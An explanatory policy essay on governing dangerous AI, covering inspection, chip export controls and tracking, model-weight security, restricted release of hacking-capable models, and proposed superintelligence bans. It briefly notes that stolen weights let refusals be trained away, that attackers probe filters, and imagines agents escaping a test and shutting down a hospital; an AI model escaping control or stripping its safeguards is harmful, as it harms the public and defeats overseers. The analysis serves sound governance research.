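AI is hard to inspect because its military and civilian uses can look alike and share the same computers. To find out whether a data centre is training a weapon or a customer service program, inspectors might need to see the code and the data. But the same computers may also hold a bank's records, a rival company's designs and the army's supply plans, so the access needed for a useful inspection would be unacceptable. There may also be too many places to visit. If inspectors can make 1,000 visits a year, they can see each of 50 sites twenty times a year, but each of 50,000 sites only once in fifty years.

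The Cold War allows a useful comparison because the same two governments negotiated over different technologies. American and Soviet officials agreed to limit long-range missiles in the 1970s, after military missiles had moved into underground silos that looked nothing like civilian launch pads. Meanwhile, spacecraft became harder to classify as military or civilian, since one that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. The Soviets wanted any agreement to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could reveal too much about American military and civilian activities in space.

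The theory does less well at explaining why the chemical weapons treaty has inspectors and the biological one doesn't. Vaynman and Volpe give chemical weapons and modern biological weapons the same scores on both variables but place them in different groups, so something else must explain the difference. Part of the reason is probably quantity. An army needs tonnes of a chemical weapon, along with plants and stores that inspectors can find, while a laboratory can regrow a germ from a small sample.

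### How AI and enhancement compare

The scores below are rough judgements. Scarce materials and visible facilities make control easier, while easy copying, high civilian value and many holders make it harder.

| Technology | Scarce materials | Visible facilities | Ease of copying | Civilian value | Holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | High | High | Low | Medium | Nine states |
| Biological weapons | Low | Low | High | High | Few suspected states, many capable laboratories |
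| Chemical weapons | Medium | Medium | Low | High | Few states, many capable plants |
| Encryption | None | None | Very high | Very high | Hundreds of companies by 1999, now almost everyone |
| Frontier AI | Medium | High for training, low for use | Very high once weights are out | Very high | Few leading developers, many users |
| Autonomous weapons | Low | Low | Medium | High for the parts | Many states and some armed groups |
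| Cognitive enhancement | Low | Low | Low | High if it works | Many drug users, few people with implants |

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models, scores medium for scarce materials because training one takes many advanced chips, which few companies can make. It gets two scores for facilities because large training centres are easy to find, which is why they can be targets under MAIM, but a finished model can run on far fewer machines in an ordinary building.

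AI models also become easier to copy after training, because anyone who has the weights can skip most of the work that a rival without them must repeat. Their civilian value is very high because the same model can write software, teach and help with research. For now only a few companies build the strongest models, and nuclear negotiators also had the advantage of dealing with few builders. But many more people may be able to use a model than build one, especially once its weights are public.

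Autonomous weapons that carry explosives are easier to recognise than frontier AI, but their cameras, motors and processors are ordinary goods. Cognitive enhancement differs most from the rest because nobody can copy the trained person who takes a mass-produced pill, and inspecting an implant requires examining its owner's body.

### Whether chips can play the part of enriched uranium

Several proposals for governing AI treat advanced chips as the counterpart of enriched uranium. A bomb-maker can download a design but still has to obtain the uranium. Training a large model likewise requires computers, however good the algorithm. Sastry and colleagues, as summarised by Hatz, argue that hardware is a better point of control than data or algorithms because it is tangible and its supply chain is concentrated. Existing export controls on chips rely on the same idea.

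Sastry and colleagues also describe where the comparison fails. Chips are harder to detect than nuclear material because they are not radioactive. Publishing a model's weights also has no nuclear equivalent. Unlike uranium, weights can be copied, so a developer whose weights leak still has the model, and thousands of other people may have it too.

Uranium and chips differ in two other ways that matter at least as much. Power stations mostly use uranium enriched to about 5%, while weapons typically use about 90%, so measuring enrichment can show that something is wrong. No measurement of a chip can show whether it will be used for work on a vaccine or a weapon. The amount of uranium a bomb needs also depends on physics and changes little, but better algorithms reduce the number of chips a model needs. If a dangerous model took 100,000 chips today and the requirement halved every year, about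 3,100 would be enough after five years. A treaty that still counted only sites with at least 100,000 chips would miss a site with 3,100.

Chips are therefore more like uranium while a model is being trained than afterwards. Counting them could help inspectors find the largest projects, but not work out what those projects are for. Vaynman and Volpe excluded components such as microprocessors from their study, so their findings are not direct evidence about a treaty on chips. They expect that most of the excluded technologies would be hard to classify and widely used, but note that states have had little reason to limit them.

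### Banning purposes instead of substances

The Biological Weapons Convention bans agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes, and it has no list of forbidden germs. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless it is meant for a permitted purpose and its type and amount fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. Under it, a company can keep chlorine to clean swimming pools, but dropping chlorine on a town is illegal. The criterion also covers new poisons as soon as someone invents them, without a treaty amendment.

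States can ban the military use of a technology while allowing its civilian use, although the overlap makes the ban harder to verify. They banned chlorine as a weapon, for example, but still allow it in swimming pools. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that restricting military AI while allowing civilian AI is "structurally impossible" because the two are identical technologies used in different settings, but the same is true of chlorine.

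An AI version might forbid states to develop or keep types of AI system, or amounts of computing power, that have no peaceful justification. The limit on quantity would be the weakest part, because quantity is weaker evidence of purpose for AI than for chemical weapons. A laboratory may need a few grams of nerve agent to test gas masks, but it would not need ten tonnes. By contrast, a developer can make a thousand copies of an AI model in an afternoon, and a company that serves hundreds of millions of customers may own far more computing power than a weapons designer would need.

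Restricting AI by "type" would work for a few specialised systems, such as a model trained only to design nerve agents. It would rarely catch a general model, because such a model nearly always has a peaceful justification. Allowing only "peaceful" uses would also rule out too much, since most governments want AI for air defence and military supply. Governments would have to name the forbidden purposes instead, and the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons have shown how hard that is.

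The criterion is more promising for purposes that states have already banned. The 1972 treaty bans developing biological weapons by any method, including with AI. A new agreement could require governments to make developers keep safeguards and records that would help prove a violation. Vaynman and Volpe similarly suggest that states manage behaviour when they cannot limit a technology itself. They admit that states could then respond only after the damage, which would be a poor answer to an engineered pandemic.

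The chemical treaty deals with part of this problem by adding lists of chemicals to its general ban, so that inspectors know what to look for. An AI agreement could list dangerous abilities and require tests for them before release. Developers already set thresholds for such abilities, but Anthropic changed its threshold for novel weapons as its models approached it. An international list would need an independent body to maintain it.

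Cognitive enhancement fits the criterion badly. A drug that improves memory has no fixed purpose, because the person who takes it decides how to use their improved memory and may change their mind later.

### Supporters and critics of the nuclear comparison

Hatz reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI and concluded that the comparison can help even where the technologies differ, by supplying concepts such as deterrence, showing which failures to avoid and making ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Toby Ord, for example, studied how Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project and concluded that AI developers should not postpone safety work in the hope that secrecy will preserve their lead.

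But the review was likely to reach a favourable verdict, because it included only works that drew lessons from nuclear history and left out those that discussed the comparison without examining a nuclear case or theory in enough depth. Hatz also counts a comparison as useful if it shows that a nuclear policy would not work for AI. That is reasonable, but almost any comparison could be counted as useful by this standard.

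The critics Hatz cites object that AI is a general-purpose technology, that private companies lead its development and that people disagree about its dangers, whereas Hiroshima had shown everyone what an atomic bomb could do. Many are particularly sceptical of an "IAEA for AI", because the original agency has had trouble enforcing its rules and software is much harder to track than uranium. *The Tragedy of Productivity* goes further and rates AI as the hardest case on all eight dimensions it compares. But it rates verification as if AI were unobservable software, overlooking the chips and data centres AI runs on.

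Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) is more hopeful about inspection. Baker points out that nuclear inspectors also had to check both companies and governments, protect secrets and count dual-use items across whole countries. He thinks the difficulties could become manageable if states focus on hardware and prepare the methods in advance. Governments may be less willing to pay for such checks while AI security is a low priority, but that could change as the dangers grow.

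Research could also make the technology easier to inspect. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) notes that arms control tends to succeed when there are clear lines between acceptable and unacceptable uses, and that researchers could help draw them by making offensive and defensive systems easier to tell apart. Putting missiles in silos made them easier to classify, although this was not the purpose. Developers could deliberately build military AI on separate chips in separate buildings, but their governments would lose the savings from sharing civilian equipment.

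Timing may be a greater obstacle than inspection. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. The treaty came 23 years after Hiroshima. The United States and China may eventually reach a similar understanding about AI, but by then the most dangerous models could be much cheaper to train, and copies of their weights could be widespread.

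## Controls on chips, models and users

Manufacturers make chips, a developer uses thousands of them to train an AI model, and people use the model through the developer's service or run their own copy. Governments and companies can add controls at any of these stages without waiting for a treaty. But a control that hinders one attacker may not affect another. For example, a state that wants to train its own models needs hundreds of thousands of chips, while a criminal gang may need only an account.

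### Export controls on chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The restrictions mainly hinder states and large foreign companies. Leading developers train their models on very large numbers of chips, for instance more than 100,000 Nvidia H100s, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). A terrorist group needs far fewer chips to run a finished model, and it can rent them.

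By late 2026 China still could not legally buy Nvidia's newest chips, Blackwell and Rubin, but the Commerce Department had been considering sales of the older H200 case by case since January. Under the conditions listed in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), sellers had to have the chips tested in the United States and could ship China no more than half as many as they shipped to American customers for domestic use. By 11 May the department had approved sales of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with links to China, according to Báo Quảng Ninh's *Mỹ chưa cần siết thêm hạn chế xuất khẩu chip Nvidia*. Tencent's share was 150,000, more than enough for a training project of the size O'Gara and colleagues mention.

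Many of these chips had not reached mainland China by November. China's government wanted companies to buy domestic chips, and about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter. Nvidia then stopped shipping them without saying why. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had long argued that keeping American chips out of China would help Chinese competitors. Beijing's restrictions weaken that argument, since the government favoured those competitors even when American chips were available.

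Chinese companies have also used chips they are not allowed to buy. American authorities believe intermediaries, many in South-East Asia, supplied them with billions of dollars' worth, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. A study described in The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models that suggest their developers trained them on Blackwell chips. The patterns cannot show whether the developers smuggled the chips or rented them abroad.

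Chinese companies can also rent computing power from data centres abroad, which matters nearly as much as smuggling. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that chips in foreign data centres could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026, according to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. A US rule that took effect on 19 November is meant to close this route. Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence if the centre will give companies based in China, Russia or 20 other countries more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) put the limit at about 750 H100s.

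That is less than 1% of the 100,000 chips in the example above, so the rule limits training strictly, though it limits the use of finished models less. A company could stay under the limit and still have about 100,000 chips by renting 700 at each of 143 unconnected data centres. It would struggle to train one leading model that way, because chips that train a model together must exchange data very fast, but it could run many copies of a finished one. The rule also depends on data centres finding out who really owns their customers.

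Congress may soon write further limits into law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by 3 December congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed.

- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months.
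- The Match Act would restrict sales to China of the machines that make chips, including those of the Dutch company ASML.
- The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have location tracking or some other check on where they are.

Nearly all of these controls restrain foreigners and their suppliers, while the American government can use as many chips as it can buy. The AI Overwatch Act would be a partial exception. The version a House committee approved in January would let Congress block an export licence by joint resolution, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). This would limit a president who wanted to allow chip sales to a rival, although the president could veto the resolution.

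### Chips that report where they are

The time a chip takes to answer a signal shows roughly how far away it is. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip answers a computer in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 2,000 kilometres, so the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away and cannot be in China. A smuggler can delay the answer, which makes the chip seem further away, but cannot make it arrive sooner. To fake a closer location, he would have to copy the chip's secret key to a device in Singapore.

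Nvidia already sells something similar, software called Fleet Intelligence that reports the location and condition of chips in a customer's data centre. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, pointed out that it cannot switch a chip off and that operators could decline to install it. On 30 November 2026, days before senators questioned Huang about exports, Nvidia announced that foreign companies that rent out its chips would have to use the software. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reported that the software covered more than 100,000 chips, but that Nvidia had named no penalty for refusing. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) noted that knowing where a chip is does not reveal who is using it.

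The chip industry's trade body had called compulsory tracking "potentially infeasible". But Congressman Bill Foster says in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) that Nvidia's representatives said in private, "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia's own product supports his account for basic tracking. Tracking may not survive a determined attempt to defeat it, however, and O'Gara and colleagues list physical tampering by well-resourced attackers among the main unsolved problems.

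The Chip Security Act may also allow weak checks, because the version that passed committee in March would accept "periodic" inspections in place of location signals. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can prepare for them. The objection is sound, and nuclear inspectors make short-notice visits for the same reason.

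O'Gara and colleagues also describe mechanisms that remain at the research stage:

- chips that produce a trustworthy report of how much computing a project used, without exposing the model or its data;
- encrypted links that limit how many chips can work together;
- chips that stop working unless they hold a valid licence, which someone would have to renew.

The limit on linked chips would do the most to prevent anyone from secretly training a very powerful model, and ordinary users would hardly notice it. Trustworthy reports could even restrain governments, if two rivals agreed to exchange them. But a government that could disable everyone else's chips by refusing to renew their licences would be much harder to resist, which is the danger in Forethought's coup scenarios.

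### Protecting the weights

A state that stole a leading model's weights would escape most of these controls. Training GPT-4 cost a reported $78 million, but a state that stole it would need only enough computing power to run it, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words (RAND, 2024). No company could then ban the state, read its requests or keep it from training away the model's refusals. Export controls would still limit how many copies the state could run.

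RAND proposes five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should usually stop.

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who attack whatever looks easy |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist organisations and disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking agencies in their routine operations |
| SL5 | The best of those agencies when the theft is a top priority |

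The gap between the last two levels is large because a determined state can keep trying. If a company's defences stop 95% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 will succeed. For SL4, RAND considers agencies that can run more than 100 such operations a year.

A company can make a model's weights harder to steal by limiting how fast data can leave the equipment that holds them. If the weights take up two terabytes and the limit is one gigabyte an hour, copying them all would take 83 days, during which someone may notice. Text answers to customers are tiny, so they can still get through. The company can also keep the weights in a few places and give very few people access, but these measures slow down research, so a company in a race may put them off.

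Companies have no agreed standard for the highest level of security, though *Securing AI from exfiltration* reports that a group called the SL5 Task Force is developing one. Even if the weights were perfectly protected, a rival could still learn the ideas behind them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that some of these ideas could leak in a short conversation or from a glimpse of a screen.

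Security of this kind restrains outsiders and dishonest employees, but it does not limit what the company's leaders do with the model. It may not keep out their own government either, since RAND expects companies to find this much harder where the intelligence services have a history of using state power for such operations at home.

### Restricted release of Mythos Preview and Astra

A developer with a dangerous model can still choose its users. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser. This ability came from general improvements in programming and in working without supervision, not from training specifically for hacking. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to nearly 50 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the security company CrowdStrike, instead of selling it to the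 public, so that the partners could repair their software first. It later invited about 150 more organisations, including power, water and health care providers, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*.

In September, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first of its models that it rated "Critical" for cyber ability. It restricted the model's hacking abilities instead of withholding the whole model. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use its full abilities. This lets more people benefit from the rest of the model, but the restriction depends on refusals and filters that attackers can probe every day, which they could not do if they had no access to the model.

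Restricted access to Mythos Preview failed on the day of its announcement, when a few people in a private online forum got into the model through one of Anthropic's outside suppliers. The Sociable's *Unauthorized access to Anthropic’s Mythos model raises AI security concerns* repeats Bloomberg's report that they did not use it for hacking. Anthropic found no evidence of a breach of its own systems.

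The risk of such leaks grows with the number of partners. If each partner had an independent 1% chance of letting an outsider in, 50 partners would have about a 40% chance of at least one leak, and 200 would have about an 87% chance. But a smaller programme would leave more hospitals and utilities without help. In October, Anthropic responded by merging its programmes into three levels of access, as Todd describes in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

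Restricting a model's release to chosen users can keep it from criminals who have no inside contact and cannot steal the weights. The restriction binds the company only as long as the company wants it to, and a government can ask to be one of those users.

### How much time a restriction buys

The restriction loses most of its value once anyone can download an equally capable model. In recent measurements, the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones overall, and two open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. Defenders therefore have roughly that long to find the flaws, fix them and get the fixes installed. The table uses invented figures to show how two organisations might fare.

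| | Large software company | Small water utility |
|---|---|---|
| Time to confirm a flaw | 20 days | 20 days |
| Time to write and test a repair | 30 days | 60 days |
| Time to install it everywhere | 10 days | 180 days |
| Days exposed if attackers catch up in 4 months | 0 | 140 |
| Days exposed if they catch up in 7 months | 0 | 50 |

Project Glasswing's early results suggest that many defenders would miss the deadline. Anthropic's models produced 26,153 findings in five months. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared Anthropic's published records and found 202 flaws listed as fixed on the main list and 421 on another page. Even the higher figure is only 1.6% of the findings. Fewer than one finding in ten had reached the software's maintainers. Anthropic says the slowest step is having humans check the findings.

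Garrity works for a company that sells information about software flaws. The percentages also overstate the backlog, because some findings are wrong or unimportant. Claude rated 91.5% of one group of flaws as highly serious or critical, while the maintainers gave that rating to 51.3%. The developer of curl, a program that transfers data in many products, found one real vulnerability among five reports from Mythos. But false reports also take up maintainers' time, and many maintainers are volunteers.

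Finding more flaws would therefore help less than paying people to check and repair the ones already found. Defenders would do best to start with software that millions of others depend on, make updates automatic, and disconnect old equipment that nobody can repair. Glasswing partners also need to be able to warn others about the flaws they find. Their original agreements with Anthropic included confidentiality terms, which the company relaxed in May, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*.

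Four months to prepare is much less useful against biological weapons, because a country needs years to build up vaccine stocks and hospital capacity, while a software company can release a fix overnight. Controls on materials, such as screening DNA orders, matter more for biological weapons because they keep working after the model has spread.

Governments could try to lengthen the lag. If Chinese developers did train their open-weight models on Blackwell chips, better enforcement of the export rules might delay their next ones. Singh reported that American policymakers have also discussed restricting Chinese open-weight models themselves. That would stop law-abiding American companies from using them, but a hacker could still download a copy elsewhere.

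### The case for open weights

Supporters of open weights see restricted release as itself a danger. Under Project Glasswing, one company decided which organisations, about 200 in all, could use its model to look for flaws in widely used software. Many were among the world's richest companies. A small hospital, a newspaper that criticises its government or a university in a poor country had to rely on the goodwill of the chosen organisations.

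Nobody can take back downloaded weights, even if a government pressures their developer. Outsiders can also examine the weights for hidden loyalties, run them without sending private data to anyone, and adapt them to languages and problems that large companies ignore.

The main argument against releasing a model's weights is that release is permanent. A developer can correct a closed model within hours of finding that it helps people make weapons, but anyone can keep using an old version of an open-weight model with its refusals removed.

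The case for releasing a model's weights depends on what the model can do. For hacking, the case for release after a delay is good, because defenders benefit from the same ability and can use the delay to repair their systems. The case is much weaker for a model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, because one user could cause enormous harm and millions of well-meaning users could do little to prevent it. Restricting a model concentrates power, but sharing access among several trusted bodies, as Forethought recommends, would reduce that problem without giving the model to everyone.

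### Laws, promises and early warnings

Voluntary restrictions last only as long as a company's willingness to lose customers, so several governments have begun to regulate developers.

| Measure | What it involves | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| European Union's AI Act | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks. Since August 2026 the European Commission can demand information, test models, impose fines and have a model withdrawn. | Companies that offer models in Europe, wherever they are based. The act exempts AI used only for military or national security purposes. |
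| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 large developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. | Companies |
| Illinois audit law | Audits of AI developers' safety practices | Companies |
| White House accord of September 2026 | Six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. | Nobody in law |

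Audits are useful because a published safety plan reveals little about what a company actually does. For example, Anthropic's biological filters were missing from its contractors' platforms for about a year, and an auditor who tested those platforms might have noticed sooner. But auditors have a reason to be lenient when the company chooses and pays them.

The White House accord is the weakest of the four because a company that breaks it faces embarrassment at most. But it covers all six companies, which makes it harder for any of them to argue that caution would only help its rivals. Its commitments are about what companies do, so it would not stop a president from using their models against political opponents. The European act would not stop an army from building AI weapons either.

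Another way to use the months before a dangerous ability spreads is to require developers to disclose it early. In May 2026 President Trump was due to sign an order that would let the federal government warn critical institutions, before an AI model's public release, about flaws the model had found. He postponed the signing, reportedly because he and the technology industry had objections. Such warnings would cost companies far less than a ban on release. But they would help only institutions able to act on them, and foreign intelligence services would learn from them which models were worth stealing.

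The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel to warn each other about AI incidents. Their announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ mainly in that the Americans wrote "super intelligence" where the Chinese wrote "AI". Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need to make its companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be to require a warning.

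The channel would be most useful when a victim cannot tell an accident from an attack. Suppose agents that escaped from an American test shut down a hospital in Shanghai. If Washington called within the hour, explained what had happened and helped stop the agents, Beijing would have less reason to retaliate. But a government that had ordered the attack could make the same call and lie. The channel could make an accidental war less likely, but it does not prohibit either government from using AI as a weapon.

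### Proposals to prohibit superintelligence

Most of the controls above affect who gets a powerful system or how they use it, but some people want nobody to build a superintelligence at all. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing one until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Its signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. No country has passed a law prohibiting superintelligence, but in September 2026 Alex Sobel introduced a bill to do so in the British Parliament, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced one in the American Congress.

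The argument for a ban on superintelligence is that even if the other controls all worked, one government or company could still gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. Export controls would make an American monopoly more likely. Under a ban there would be no such advantage to win, so governments and companies would have less reason to race, steal model weights or attack a rival's data centres, as states would threaten to do under MAIM. Stopping a project would also be easier than taking a finished superintelligence away from its owner.

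Opponents answer that nobody can say exactly where advanced AI ends and superintelligence begins. Lawmakers could limit the amount of computing used in training, which inspectors can partly check in advance, but better algorithms would let developers build more capable models within the limit. Lawmakers could instead forbid certain abilities, but a developer might not discover that a model has them until after training. A workable law would probably need a computing limit that falls over time and tests during training.

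Even a successful ban could prevent cures for diseases, because a system able to design weapons might also have found them. A ban would also do nothing about the misuse of existing models.

The larger difficulty is enforcing a ban against states. A British or American law could stop companies in those countries, but it would restrain the government only if it covered secret military projects and gave someone outside the executive the power to inspect them. It would not bind China, and each government would fear that the other was continuing in secret. An international ban would need ways to find large groups of chips and check what they were doing. The hardware mechanisms meant to provide these checks are unfinished. Until such checks exist, the countries most able to build a superintelligence would have to trust each other to have stopped.
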